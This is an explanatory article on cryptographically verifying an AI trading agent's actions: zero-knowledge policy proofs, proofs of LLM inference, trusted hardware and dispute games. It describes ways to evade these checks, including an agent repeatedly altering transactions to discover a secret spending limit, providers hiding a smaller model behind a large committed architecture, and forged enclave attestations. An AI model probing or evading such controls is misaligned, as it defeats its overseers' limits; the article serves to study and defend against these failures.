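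The interpreter stays the same when the rules change. If the company built its rules into a circuit instead, every change would create a new verification key and require a new verifier contract on every chain. Proofs are slower with an interpreter because it has to handle any rule the company might write, but Fatonie and colleagues accept this tradeoff.

The verdict has no field for a running total, so it can't enforce a cap of 200 USDC a day on its own. The engine could approve two swaps of 150 USDC in one day with consecutive sequence numbers, and both proofs would be valid. Fatonie and colleagues leave such quotas to another proposal, ERC-8312, but the counter in Alice's wallet is enough to enforce her cap.

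The standard is still a draft. Ethereum's editors had merged it into the standards repository by late August 2026, but it can't become final until two other drafts it depends on are final, including ERC-8004, the agent registry. Its developers were still discussing changes in September.

The implementation also does less than the design describes. On 5 August, Fatonie and colleagues wrote in their forum thread that the working circuit was not yet an interpreter and that nobody had audited the code. The circuit proves only that an action is on a secret allowlist. According to their advice to another developer, each entry is an action commitment that fixes the complete call and its sequence number. The company would therefore have to add Alice's exact swap to the list before it could prove that the swap is allowed. The late-August version of the draft calls the circuit an interpreter but does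 not list rule evaluation among the circuit's tasks.

### Check and execution in one transaction

Suppose an ordinary web service checks a proof for a swap of 150 USDC and replies "permitted". The agent can then send the exchange a request to swap 300 USDC. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández emphasize that a valid proof doesn't imply that the approved request will be the one executed. Even if the agent is honest, circumstances can change between the check and the action.

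A smart contract can close the first gap because an Ethereum transaction takes effect completely or not at all. In the example code for ERC-8354, a single function receives the call, hashes it, compares the hash with the verdict, uses up the verdict and makes the call. It passes the exchange the same bytes it hashed, so the agent cannot replace them in between. If the swap fails, the whole transaction fails and the nullifier remains unused.

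This protection depends on the wallet computing the hash itself. If the wallet accepted a hash from the agent, the agent could supply the approved swap's hash with the bytes of a different swap. Splitting the work into two transactions would also weaken this protection, because the second might still run if Alice revoked the mandate after the first. *ERC-8273* (Li, Zha and colleagues, 2025) ties the two steps together differently, by keeping the authorization in transient storage. Ethereum erases this storage at the end of each transaction, so later transactions can't use the authorization.

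However, the example code for ERC-8354 seems to omit a necessary check. The guard contract includes its own policy domain in the hash, but it uses the domain named in the verdict to select the program and verifier, and it never checks that the two domains match. If the registry lets outsiders add domains, an attacker could register one with a verifier that accepts everything, then submit a verdict that names this domain and contains the hash the guard contract expects. The contract would then execute any call the attacker chose. Requiring the two domains to match would prevent this.

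Even a correct guard contract guarantees only which call is made, not its effects. The price of ether may change after the engine evaluates the swap, although the minimum amount in the call data limits the loss. The commitment also contains the exchange's address but not its code, so if the exchange's owners can replace the program behind that address, the approved call may do something different. A contract can't combine the check and the execution for an action outside the chain, such as a bank transfer.

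### Why the company doesn't just sign

The company knows the rules and runs the engine, so it could instead evaluate the swap itself and sign "allowed". SamWilsn, who reviewed the proposal, asked in the forum discussion of *ERC-8354* what the proof adds to such a signature. One developer replied that the proof is for the other party, who can confirm that an agent followed its rules without seeing the rules. Another said that a signature would require blind trust in the company, whereas the proof shows that the exact hidden policy ran.

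But the company also chooses the policy. The draft warns that a ruleset that allows everything still produces valid proofs. The company can also get a forbidden trade approved by registering a new ruleset that permits it. It can't, however, apply one ruleset to Alice and later show an auditor another, because the auditor can compare the disclosed rules with the published hash. According to the draft, a company that will disclose its ruleset to nobody remains unaccountable despite the proofs. The proof is therefore more useful than a signature if somebody may eventually inspect the rules.

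The auditor would also have to inspect the interpreter, because one that ignores its rules and always returns "allow" still produces valid proofs. Fatonie and colleagues want developers to publish the interpreter's specification, source code and review history in a separate registry. Such a record can be false, but it at least names someone responsible for it. If the company replaces the interpreter, the registry publishes a notice of the change, and the draft advises treating an unexplained replacement like a revocation.

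### Old rules and repeated attempts

When the company updates its ruleset, the old policy root can remain valid for a period the company sets, which is one hour in the project's tests. This gives copies of the registry on other chains time to update and keeps verdicts already on their way to the guard contract from failing. With a one-hour period, if the company bans a token at noon, the engine can still issue valid verdicts for it under the old rules until one o'clock. The company can stop this immediately only by revoking the entire domain, which blocks every agent that depends on it.

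The expiry time involves a similar choice. Alice's agent can't trade while the policy engine is down unless it already has a verdict. A verdict valid for a day would outlast most outages, but the agent could also use it long after the market has changed.

A persistent agent may be able to work out secret rules. Later in the *ERC-8354* discussion, a participant pointed out that if refusals leave no record, an agent can keep changing a transaction until it passes. For example, an agent can find a hidden limit between 0 and 1,023 USDC in ten attempts by halving the range each time. The developers agreed that refusals need a record. A record lets the company notice the attempts and block the agent, but it doesn't stop the attempts itself.

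An honest agent can't tell a correct refusal from a mistake. The verdict shows whether a rule forbids the action, no rule permits it, or the evaluation failed, but it doesn't identify the rule. Alice would have to ask the company or rely on an auditor.

### Errors in the circuit

All these guarantees depend on the circuit containing every constraint it needs. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) examined 141 actual vulnerabilities in software that uses SNARKs, the family of succinct proofs that includes Groth16. A proof system that is secure on paper can still have a faulty implementation, so the paper objects to the common view that these systems are "just math".

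A missing constraint is easy to overlook. Suppose Alice has a secret limit m of 100 USDC, and the agent wants to prove that a total of 150 is within it. The circuit can ask for a number d such that

150 + d = m

and require d to lie between 0 and 2⁶⁴. But a circuit calculates modulo a large prime r, which means that it starts again at zero after r − 1. If the programmer forgets the range for d, the agent can choose d = r − 50. The sum is then r + 100, which the circuit treats as 100, and the agent has a valid proof that 150 is within a limit of 100. Ordinary tests may not reveal the error, because the normal software would never choose such a d.

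Tornado Cash, a privacy service on Ethereum, had this kind of error in 2019. A hash circuit it used assigned a value to its output but didn't constrain the output, so an attacker could have proved a deposit that never happened and withdrawn other people's money. The developers exploited the error themselves to move the money to safety.

The mistake can also be in the program that checks the proof. In May 2025, the Solana Foundation disclosed that the Solana blockchain's verifier for confidential token transfers left some values out of a hash it used to generate unpredictable challenges. An attacker could have forged proofs and created tokens from nothing, though the foundation knew of no attack.

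A simpler mistake is for a guard contract to accept nullifiers of r or more, which lets an attacker use the same proof five or six times. Ethereum stores numbers of up to 256 bits, while the group order r has 254 bits on the curve that Groth16 verifiers use there. The curve operations give the same result for N and N + r, but the two numbers are different entries in a list of used nullifiers.

People have had little time to find such errors in the newer authorization systems. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández had to correct the policy check in their circuit during a revision. junbeomlee writes that "Circuit soundness is the policy" and recommends small circuits that people can audit. junbeomlee also recommends including a version number in the policy's commitment so that proofs from a retired circuit no longer work. Alice can limit the damage further by having her wallet compare the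 day's total with her 200 USDC cap outside the circuit. A forged proof could then get a forbidden trade past the company's rules, but it couldn't raise her cap.

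## Proving that a stated model produced the output

The fourth claim about Alice's swap is that the stated model produced it from the stated inputs. The policy check can't establish this because it takes the proposed swap as given, and its result is the same whether a model chose the swap or the server's operator typed it in. A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model) can establish it. Such a proof works like a proof about a policy, but the computation is much larger.

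### The statement and the commitment

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) writes the public statement as (A, x, y, Com(W)). Here A is the model's architecture (the type, number and size of its layers), x is the prompt, y is the output, and Com(W) is a commitment to the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The verifier accepts if some weights match the commitment and make the architecture produce y from x. In Alice's case, x would contain her instructions and the text of the news article, and y would contain the order to swap 150 USDC for ether.

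The provider commits to the weights once and uses the same commitment for every proof. An ordinary hash would be impractical because each proof would have to hash billions of weights again. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) instead uses a polynomial commitment, which treats the weights as values of a polynomial. The provider can later prove the polynomial's value at one point without revealing the rest. The scheme needs no secret setup, but it relies on elliptic curves. If someone broke the curve, a provider could pass off different weights as the ones it committed to.

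### From decimals to a finite field

Language models calculate with floating-point numbers, whereas proof systems use a finite field, the integers modulo a large prime. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) converts each number x to an integer q, a step called quantization, using the formula x = S(q − z), where S is the step size and z is the integer that stands for zero. With S = 0.01 and z = 0, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37, and an input of 1.25 becomes 125. Their product, 4,625, is in steps of 0.0001. To return to steps of 0.01, the prover divides by 100 and rounds to 46, so the result is 0.46 instead of 0.4625.

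A finite field has no operation for rounding. The prover therefore supplies 46 as part of the witness and proves that

4,625 = 100 × 46 + d

for some d between −50 and 49. Without this range check the prover could choose almost any result, as with the faulty circuit for Alice's secret limit. Range checks take up much of the proving time, so Qu and colleagues merge neighboring rounding steps.

Quantization changes the model slightly. Sun and colleagues measured the effect on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose by less than 0.1 on a standard collection of web text, and by less than 0.01 for models with 13 billion weights. But a small average change can still alter a particular answer. If "buy" and "wait" are almost equally likely, rounding may change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Alice's agent should therefore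 act on the quantized model's output. If the provider runs its usual floating-point version instead, it may be unable to prove that an answer came from the stated model, even when it did.

### A two-by-two matrix product

Most of a model's work consists of matrix products. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs U by its weights V:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
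| V | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C = UV | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

Repeating this calculation takes only eight multiplications, but for two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns it takes about 69 billion. The sum-check protocol avoids the repetition. It numbers the rows and columns 0 and 1 and describes each matrix by a polynomial:

u(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k

v(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j

c(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij

For instance, c(1, 1) = 50 is the bottom right entry of C. The polynomials also have values at points that are not rows or columns. If C is correct, c(i, j) = u(i, 0)v(0, j) + u(i, 1)v(1, j) holds at those points too. The check then goes as follows, with small numbers in place of random field elements:

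1. The verifier chooses i = 3 and j = 2 and computes c(3, 2) = 121.
2. The prover sends the polynomial g(k) = u(3, k) · v(k, 2) = 49 + 21k + 2k².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121.
4. The verifier chooses k = 5 and computes g(5) = 204.
5. The prover states that u(3, 5) = 12 and v(5, 2) = 17, and proves the second value from the commitment to the weights. The verifier checks that 12 × 17 = 204.

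Suppose the prover claims that the last entry of C is 51. Then c(3, 2) becomes 127, but the true g still gives 121, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the false one passes the check at a random k with probability at most 2/p, which is negligible for a prime p of about 250 bits.

For a matrix with 4,096 columns, the protocol writes k as 12 binary digits and repeats steps 2 to 4 for each digit. The prover must still compute the product, but its extra work grows only with the number of entries. In a full model, the verifier starts from the final output and works backward through the layers. Each layer's check ends with a claim about that layer's inputs, such as u(3, 5) = 12, which the previous layer's check must confirm.

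### Nonlinear functions

A model also needs functions such as the exponential, which additions and multiplications in a field cannot easily reproduce. For these, the prover uses a public table of inputs and outputs and shows that every pair it used is in the table. Sun and colleagues rely on the fact that the values s₁, s₂, … all occur in a table t₁, t₂, … exactly when there are counts m₁, m₂, … for which

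Σ 1/(X + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X + tⱼ)

If the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the prover used 2, 3 and 2, the counts are 0, 2 and 1, and both sides equal 2/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 3). A forged value of 7 would add 1/(X + 7) on the left, which no counts could match. The verifier only needs to compare the two sides at one random X. For a function, the prover first combines each input and its output into a single number.

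Softmax, the function that turns a row of scores into positive shares that sum to 1, is harder because each share depends on the whole row, and no table could list every possible row. Sun and colleagues shift the scores by a constant so that their exponentials already sum to 1, then split each shifted score into digits. Since exp(−(a + 256b)) = exp(−a) · exp(−256b), each digit can have its own small table. With three digits in base 256, three tables of 256 entries replace one with 16.8 million. The prover doesn't have to justify the constant, because checking that the shares sum to 1, apart from rounding, is enough.

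### Sampling

The final layer gives a score for each possible next token. If the program always picks the token with the highest score, the proof can check this directly. Many services instead draw the token at random, so the proof must also include the seed, the number the program uses to generate its random choices. Gong and colleagues assume a public, committed seed, so the same prompt, weights and seed always give the same output.

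If the server's operator can choose the seed after seeing the prompt, it can influence the output and still produce a valid proof. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of buying a token that the operator wants to sell. The operator would need about 50 attempts on average to find a seed that leads to this purchase. Committing to the seed before seeing the prompt prevents this unless the operator can predict the prompt. Deriving the seed from both the operator's committed number and one that Alice chooses afterwards would be safer.

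### From one pass to a whole transcript

zkLLM, by Sun and colleagues, was the first proof system built specifically for large language models. For models with 13 billion weights and a sequence of 2,048 tokens, it produced a proof in under 15 minutes on a GPU, using about 23 gigabytes of memory. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took one to three seconds to check. The following year, zkGPT proved a pass of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in under 25 seconds on a server without a GPU, with a proof of 101 kilobytes.

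One pass through the model yields only one new token, while an agent's answer may need thousands. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also describes zkGPT as a partial implementation and says that zkLLM covers only certain components, such as softmax. DeepProve is a competing system, and Sun and colleagues claim that zkLLM proves the entire inference process. But *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that earlier systems prove only the central computation of a single inference.

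zkAgent aims to prove everything an agent's provider does, including converting tokens into numbers, encoding their positions, running the model's layers, and choosing each output token. This is practical because one pass through the model is enough to verify the whole transcript. When a language model processes a text, a mask prevents each position from using anything that comes later. Suppose the model receives "Trade:" and generates "swap", "150" and "USDC" in three passes. If the prover later feeds all four pieces through the model at once, the position of "Trade:" gives the same scores as in the first pass. The proof checks that these scores lead to "swap", that the scores at "swap" lead to "150", and so on.

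Proving a whole transcript in a single pass covers fewer positions than proving each token separately, and the difference grows with the transcript's length. For 512 tokens, separate proofs that each cover all the text so far would cover 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 131,328 positions in total. A single pass covers 512, about 1/257 as many.

This method would fail if quantization depended on the text. Many systems choose the step size S from the largest number they encounter, so a large number late in the transcript would change the rounding at earlier positions, and the single pass might no longer reproduce the original tokens. Wang and colleagues therefore derive the quantization from the weights alone. They also designed it so that an honest prover can always complete a proof, even for an unusual input.

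The model doesn't write the text its tools return, so the proof needs separate evidence for that text. For data from a website, zkAgent attaches a zkTLS proof, which authenticates what a server sent over an encrypted connection. For a program's output, it attaches a proof from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, the kind of system Lin and colleagues use for an agent's own code. zkAgent combines all of these into one proof, so a provider can't invent a search result to influence what the agent does next.

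In the main test, which used GPT-2 and 512 tokens, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes in total, and verification took 0.42 seconds. Wang and colleagues report that proving was 767 times as fast as with zkGPT, and verification 10,384 times as fast. That would mean zkGPT took about 307 seconds per token to prove, over 12 times its published figure. The longer text may explain the difference, but the speedup depends heavily on the conditions of the comparison.

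In their second test, proving a real coding assistant's run took 99.74 seconds and verifying it took 0.28 seconds. The abstract doesn't include the model behind this run or the hardware for either test. At 0.40 seconds per token, 99.74 seconds would correspond to only about 250 tokens, which is short for a coding session. GPT-2 is much too weak to be a useful agent. The paper is a preprint that its developers list as under review at USENIX Security.

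DeepProve uses a similar shortcut, checking the finished output sequence instead of repeating the generation. Gailly and colleagues report speeds of 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. The project's code repository, *deep prove*, lists lower speeds of 67 and 27 tokens per minute on a server with 24 processor cores and 504 gigabytes of memory.

### The largest model so far

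Attestable, an Israeli startup, claims practical proofs for Gemma 4 31B, the largest model for which any company makes such a claim, with 31 billion weights. The startup announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, according to Calcalist's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable reports 53 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 GPU for a sequence of 16,000 tokens, with proofs of 4.35 to 7.92 mebibytes (MiB) that take well under a second to verify.

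If 53 tokens per second is the speed of proving, Attestable is about 20 times as fast as zkAgent, on a model at least 20 times as large as GPT-2. That would be a remarkable advance, but outsiders can't yet check the claim. Attestable calls its figures alpha results, and noze notes that the company has not named its proof system or published anything that would let others repeat the test. Attestable also hasn't stated the total proving time or the memory required.

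*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method that lets a client verify the output of Llama 2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, using 179 megabytes of local storage. The client sends its query to two servers, and the method assumes that they don't cooperate with each other. This protects the client who takes part, but it doesn't give a smart contract a proof to check later.

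| Test | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 2,048 | GPU | Under 15 minutes for one pass |
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | One pass | CPU server | Under 25 seconds for one pass |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 | 512 | Not in the abstract | 0.40 seconds per token |
| *deep prove* | GPT-2 | 512 | 24-core CPU server | 7.6 minutes in total |
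| *deep prove* | Gemma 3 | 512 | 24-core CPU server | 19 minutes in total |
| Attestable, according to noze | Gemma 4 31B | 16,000 | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens per second |

### Long transcripts and parallel proving

Agents often read and write much more than 512 tokens. Suppose Alice's agent uses a model whose proofs cost 1,000 times as much per token as those for GPT-2, and processes 100,000 tokens of news before it trades. If the cost grows linearly, zkAgent's figure gives

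0.40 × 1,000 × 100,000 = 4 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 463 days on the same hardware. Linear growth is somewhat optimistic, because in most models each token also takes all earlier tokens into account, and that part of the work grows with the square of the length. On the other hand, at Attestable's claimed speed the same number of tokens would take about half an hour, although its prover currently accepts only 16,000 at a time. Until someone repeats that test, estimates for large models remain very uncertain.

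Parallel proving would shorten the wait. After the provider has run the model, it has the inputs and outputs of every layer, so different machines can prove different layers at the same time. *NANOZK* produces a separate proof for each layer in this way. The verifier must check every proof and confirm that each layer's output is the next layer's input. Gailly and colleagues raised their throughput to 1,855 tokens per minute by distributing the work.

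Splitting the work perfectly across 10,000 machines would cut the 463 days to 67 minutes, but the total would still be about 11,000 machine-hours. At $2 per machine-hour, the proof would cost about $22,000, while Alice's agent can trade at most 1,400 USDC over the week.

A provider could instead answer calls without proofs and later prove only the ones an auditor selects, which Gong and colleagues also describe. If the auditor picks 1% of calls at random, a provider that cheats on 100 calls has a 37% chance of going undetected. Random audits may be enough when the penalty is high, but they can't stop a provider from swapping the model on a particular call.

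### Proofs that a contract has verified

Smart contracts have verified proofs of inference, but the well-documented cases involve small models on test networks. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a contract for agents that buy answers from a model. The agent places its payment in the contract, and the provider immediately sends an answer. The provider receives the money only after the contract verifies a proof that a particular model computed the answer from the agent's input. If no valid proof arrives in time, the agent can take its money back.

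On the test network of Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, opening and settling one such payment took about 970,000 gas, and a request cost about $0.018. On Ethereum itself, the same gas would have cost about 10 cents at November's median gas price. Generating a proof took 2 to 22 seconds. The developer says the method is practical on ordinary hardware for models with up to a few tens of millions of weights. That is enough for a program that scores a trade for risk, but not for the language model that chooses the trade.

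Proof size is another obstacle. The 10.7 MiB proof for GPT-2 in *deep prove* would need about 180 million gas for its call data alone, three times what an Ethereum block allows. The prover can avoid this by instead submitting a second, much smaller proof that it has checked the first one.

Amaya (2026), in *Verifying a 14-Billion Parameter Neural Network On-Chain*, claims to have done this for Qwen2.5-14B. He reports that on 17 April 2026 a contract on the test network of Starknet, another blockchain connected to Ethereum, accepted a proof of one pass through the model. The proof was 942 field elements, about 30 kilobytes, and verification cost about 0.001 STRK, Starknet's currency.

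One reason for caution is that Amaya works for BitSage, which developed the system. Another is that he writes that the model has 281 transformer layers, while Qwen2.5-14B has 48. The number may count individual matrix products, but 281 would better fit the related Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers with seven weight matrices each, plus one at the output. BitSage's *Mathematically Verified ML* names Qwen3-14B and gives a proving time of 37.64 seconds. The same page says that zkLLM doesn't use a GPU, although Sun and colleagues wrote it for one. It also lists a contract with "trusted submitter control", which suggests that not everyone can submit proofs to it. Anyone can inspect the transaction, but they would still have to confirm that the circuit and the committed weights belong to the stated model.

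### What a commitment to secret weights tells an outsider

If a model's weights are public, anyone can compute their commitment and compare it with the one in the proof. Companies that sell access to their models usually keep the weights secret, so outsiders can't do this. From one proof, outsiders learn only that the provider had some weights that match the commitment and produce the output. If two proofs have the same commitment, outsiders can also tell that both used the same weights. Alice could therefore include the commitment in her mandate, and her wallet could refuse a swap if the provider replaced the model on the third day.

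The commitment doesn't show who trained the model, on what data, how good it is, or even how large it effectively is. Gong and colleagues show that a provider can publish a large architecture but choose weights that leave many parts doing nothing useful, such as layers that pass their input on unchanged. The provider can then run a much smaller model and still produce valid proofs for the large one. This doesn't violate proof soundness, because the committed weights really do give that output, but a customer who pays for a large model gets a small one. Gong and colleagues found that Ledger Academy, a glossary from a maker of cryptocurrency hardware, describes such a proof as a certificate of the model's size.

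The developer of the payment contract found a similar limit. The contract checks proofs using a verification key that depends on the model's weights. Three independent parties rebuilt the key for one published model and confirmed it. If the model is secret, outsiders can check only that the deployed contract matches the key. This check is still useful, because one of the developer's contracts used an outdated key for a time.

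A customer can learn more by testing the model. The provider could run it on benchmark questions and prove each answer under the same commitment it uses for customers, which would make it hard to substitute a better model during the test. The results show how the committed model performs on those questions, but the model may still have hidden behavior that the questions don't trigger.

### The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir proofs

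The sum-check example depends on the prover not knowing i, j and k in advance. A contract can't easily exchange messages with the prover for every proof, so most systems use the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the prover computes these numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far. The usual security argument treats the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal function whose outputs nobody can predict without querying it. But a real hash function is a short program, and the computation being proved can contain that program.

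*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) uses this difference to attack a standard proof system based on GKR, a protocol that checks a computation layer by layer with sum-checks. In earlier examples of the transform failing, researchers had designed the proof systems to fail. The new attack works on an ordinary proof system, using an unusual computation that evaluates the hash function itself. The computation can therefore calculate the verifier's "random" numbers in advance, and the attacker can get a false result accepted.

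Experts disagree about how much this result matters in practice. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes it as exciting in theory but unlikely to break real systems, because the situation is still highly contrived. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) warns that ideal models can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in the real world.

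The result matters for proofs of inference because zkGPT combines GKR with the Fiat–Shamir transform. One repair is to use a hash function too complex for the circuit to evaluate. Another is to have the verifier choose the circuit instead of the prover, and to have someone review it. Both block the known attack, but neither rules out other attacks. Putting the proof inside a Groth16 proof for the contract wouldn't help, because the outer proof shows only that the inner one passed its check.

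When the model is stated, the provider can't choose the circuit freely, because the architecture is public. But if the weights are secret, the provider still chooses those, and a large neural network can imitate many other programs. It is unclear whether anyone could exploit this to forge a proof, but public weights would at least let others look for such an attack.

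## Trusted hardware, dispute games and re-execution instead of proofs

Proving one answer from a large model could cost more than the 1,400 USDC that Alice's agent may trade in a week. Other methods provide much cheaper evidence for the fourth claim, that the stated model produced the swap. The processor can report which program it runs, challengers can earn money by exposing wrong results, or other people can run the model again. Each of these methods requires Alice to trust somebody she wouldn't have to trust if she had a proof.

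### An agent key created inside the processor

A trusted execution environment keeps a program in encrypted memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of the loaded software, called a measurement. The machine includes this measurement in a report, which Intel calls a quote. An attestation key on the machine signs the quote, and Intel's certificates authenticate the key (*Proof of Cloud*, 2025). Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the verifier also needs a report from the GPU.

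For Alice's agent, this could work as follows:

1. The provider starts a program that contains a hash of the model's weights and refuses to load any others. The processor measures the program.
2. The program creates the agent key inside the protected memory, so the operator never sees it.
3. The program puts a hash of the matching public key into a field of the report that it can fill freely, and the machine signs the report.
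4. Alice's wallet checks the report, compares the measurement with the one she approved, and records the agent key.
5. The program then signs only swaps that the model has produced, along with hashes of the input and output.

On the third day, the wallet only has to check an ordinary signature, which takes 3,000 gas. As long as the agent key has never left the protected memory, the signature shows that the measured program approved the swap. Keeping the key there also prevents a thief from copying it off the server.

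*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), a paper on billing for language models, sets two conditions for using attestation instead of a proof for every call: the verifier must accept the platform, and the protected program must cover the required computation. The second condition is easy to violate. If the model runs inside the protected area but an ordinary program turns its answer into a transaction, the operator can change the amount from 150 USDC to 200. Somebody also has to read the program's source code and rebuild the program from it, because a program that signs anything the operator sends it also has a valid measurement.

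### Checking the report on the chain

Automata Network runs widely used contracts for checking Intel quotes. According to its guide, *DCAP*, a verifier obtains a quote and Intel's current data about the platform, checks the certificates and the signature, then evaluates the machine's security status and the program's measurement.

The last comparison is easy to forget. According to Automata Network's *Automata DCAP Attestation*, the contract returns a success flag and the quote's contents. If Alice's wallet checked only the flag, it would accept a quote about any program on a genuine Intel machine. A system that OpenZeppelin (2025) audited avoids this by comparing the measurements with a trusted registry.

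Checking an Intel quote directly takes about 4 million gas, according to the project description *Automata DCAP Attestation* (2024). *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs* (2025) measured about 12.55 million per attestation. At November's gas price, these checks would cost about 42 cents and $1.32. Checking a report from AWS Nitro, Amazon's system for isolating programs, takes about 63 million gas, more than an Ethereum block allows.

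Verifying a succinct proof that somebody has checked the report off-chain takes much less gas than checking the report on-chain. Automata gives a figure of 300,000 gas for an Intel quote, plus two to five minutes to generate the proof. Espresso Systems' *ZK Attestation Verification* reports a reduction from 63 million to about 260,000 gas for Nitro. Alice's wallet needs this check only when it registers the agent key, so the delay hardly matters.

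### Overhead on AI processors

Protection slows a model down mainly because the CPU and GPU must encrypt the data and commands they exchange. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that sending a single task to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without it, while the GPU's own calculations were hardly affected. Throughput fell by only 1 to 3% with well-configured software, but by 30 to 40% with unsuitable settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection holds.

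Results for Nvidia's older H100 differ. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found losses of 4 to 8%, which shrank as inputs and batches grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports drops of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, but these are percentages of the slower, protected speed. As percentages of normal speed, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. Even these losses are tiny compared with the overhead of a proof.

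### The 2025 attacks on attestation keys

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that require physical access to a server. All three affected SGX, Intel's technology for isolating a single program. Two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, also affected SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for isolating a whole virtual machine. TEE.fail also affected TDX, Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Equipment | What it showed |
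|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | An attacker can read and write SGX-protected memory, and so attack the attestation keys |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | An attacker can extract an SGX attestation key and forge quotes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | The same is possible on newer servers, for both SGX and TDX, even if Intel rates the machine as fully up to date |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where part of the team works, and the figure for WireTap comes from The Hacker News (2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

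A single extracted key can sign reports about any program on any computer. A contract that accepts every genuine Intel machine is therefore only as secure as the worst-guarded one. A dishonest provider could buy another machine and extract a key from that instead of attacking its main server. Chuang and colleagues ran a language model's user interface without protection while it passed the checks, and got an Nvidia report from a different computer accepted as their own. A forged quote also passed Automata's on-chain check on a test network, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses this hardware.

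Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. This requirement rules out many outsiders, but not the server's operator, who controls both the machine and its software. The operator is also most able to type in a swap and attribute it to the model.

Intel replied to the first two attacks that its memory encryption was never meant to stop people with physical access, and that it would not list the attacks in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. It pointed out that an integrity feature in newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the third attack. AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope and plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).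 Chuang and colleagues report Intel as saying that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors.

Intel's attestation keys also use P-256, one of the curves that Valsorda suspects are broken. If he is right, an attacker might be able to forge quotes without touching a machine.

### Who guards the machine

Intel advises verifiers to know how well the machines they trust are protected. A contract could follow this advice by accepting only listed processors in secure data centers. Many blockchain projects have adopted such restrictions since the attacks, but an ordinary quote doesn't help them because it contains no information about the machine's location. The Ritual employee says he could run Google's published firmware in his basement and get a quote that looks exactly like one from Google's cloud.

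Intel has designed a remedy, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for it had not shipped when the Ritual employee wrote. Amazon's Nitro reports already carry the operator's signature, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

Alice would then have to trust the hosting company as well as the manufacturer. That may be reasonable for swaps of 200 USDC, since large data centers have armed guards and biometric locks, and few people would risk prison over trades that small. It would be less reasonable if the contract held a billion dollars, or if she feared a government that could secretly compel the hosting company to cooperate.

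### Results that stand unless someone objects

Optimistic verification uses ordinary hardware. A provider runs the model, publishes the result and deposits a stake, which is money it loses if the result turns out to be wrong. The result becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set period. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to machine learning after several blockchains had used it for ordinary transactions.

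To settle a dispute, a contract can run a single step of the computation but not the whole model. Conway and colleagues therefore describe the computation as a series of machine states S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ, each produced from the previous one by a single instruction. A Merkle root summarizes each state, including the memory. Both sides agree on S₀, which contains the model and the input, but disagree on Sₙ, which contains the output. So there must be a step where they agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. They find that step by bisection, halving the disputed range each round.

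Suppose the computation behind Alice's swap takes 2³⁰ steps, or 1,073,741,824, and the provider's version first goes wrong at step 700,000,000. The challenger publishes the root of the state at the midpoint, and the provider accepts or rejects it:

| Round | Midpoint | Same state? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 536,870,912 | Yes | 536,870,912 to 1,073,741,824 |
| 2 | 805,306,368 | No | 536,870,912 to 805,306,368 |
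| 3 | 671,088,640 | Yes | 671,088,640 to 805,306,368 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 30 | 699,999,999 | Yes | 699,999,999 to 700,000,000 |

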